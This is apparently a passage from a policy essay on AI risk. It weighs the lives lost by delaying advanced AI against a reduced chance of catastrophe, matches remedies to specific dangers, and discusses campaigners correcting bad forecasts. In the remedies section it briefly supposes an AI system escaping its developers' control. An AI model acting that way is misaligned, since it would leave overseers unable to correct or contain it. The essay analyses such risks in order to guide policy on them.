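About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent 5 percent of those deaths, or 3 million a year. Delaying it by a year pushes all the benefits back by a year, which costs about 3 million lives. Suppose also that the feared catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by:

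3 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0375 percent, or about 1 in 2,700

Now suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent and a year of extra safety work would reduce it to 4.5 percent. That would save 40 million lives on average, 13 times as many as the year's delay would lose.

The delay might also backfire. If it binds only careful developers, careless ones could take the lead. Say this would raise the risk from 5 to 5.5 percent, and that its probability is q. The average cut in risk, in percentage points, is then:

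0.5 × (1 − q) − 0.5 × q = 0.5 × (1 − 2q)

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Cut in risk needed to break even | Delay is worthwhile if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 0.0075 points | 49% |
| 3 million | 0.0375 points | 46% |
| 30 million | 0.375 points | 13% |

Multiplying the benefits by five, from 600,000 to 3 million, barely changes the result. Benefits as large as those in the last row do change it, but a delay that is more likely to backfire than to work does harm whatever the benefits are. The result therefore depends most on how the delay affects the risk, which is the number with the least evidence behind it. A campaigner who can't explain what researchers would do with the extra year, or why other developers would wait too, has not made the case for a delay.

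The arithmetic also assumes that the catastrophe is extinction. If the catastrophe would kill only 1 percent of people, the delay would need to cut the risk by 3.75 percentage points to break even, far more than the half point assumed here. People who mainly fear smaller disasters therefore can't rely on this conclusion.

Supporters of rapid progress may say that 3 million is too low, and campaigners may say that such figures come from people with a product to sell. Both could be right, since estimates of what Nigeria would gain from GM cowpea differed by a factor of two even among supporters of the crop. Two points suggest that a delay would do less harm than the example assumes. Harrison notes that people could still use existing models during a pause in training new ones. And if the main obstacles to new medicines are clinical trials and slow institutions, as Kapoor and colleagues argue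 is true of many of AI's benefits, delaying the technology by a year might delay the medicines by much less.

### Fitting the remedy to the danger

Kenya's courts blocked GM maize in every form, though milling the grain would have removed the danger of it spreading through the fields. Warnings about AI also cover several dangers with different remedies. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which would hinder an attacker regardless of the software used. For hacking, developers can give defenders early access to a new model and keep safeguards on the public version. Neither measure would do much about a system that escapes its developers' control. Amodei's waiting period targets that danger more directly, because it applies when one model helps to build the next.

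The best argument for a broader remedy is that one model can pose all these dangers at once, and nobody can recall a model after thieves have copied it. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They believe that companies are not on track to make an automated researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. If they are right about both, narrow measures would fail. But a broad pause also means giving up more benefits, so it needs stronger evidence than DNA screening does. Evidence about hacking or biological weapons is not enough on its own.

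### Correcting mistakes in public

Admitting a bad forecast can give people who call AI risk a hoax something to quote, as Greenpeace's apology over the Brent Spar did for its opponents. But keeping quiet offers little protection. Trump dismissed the whole idea of AI taking over, regardless of whether forecasters had admitted mistakes.

A correction also has to reach the people who saw the original claim. The AI Futures Project put its note about 2027 on the front page of the scenario. When it published its November forecasts in a hurry, it warned that the modelling might contain errors and asked readers to report them. Other campaigners could do both with very little effort.
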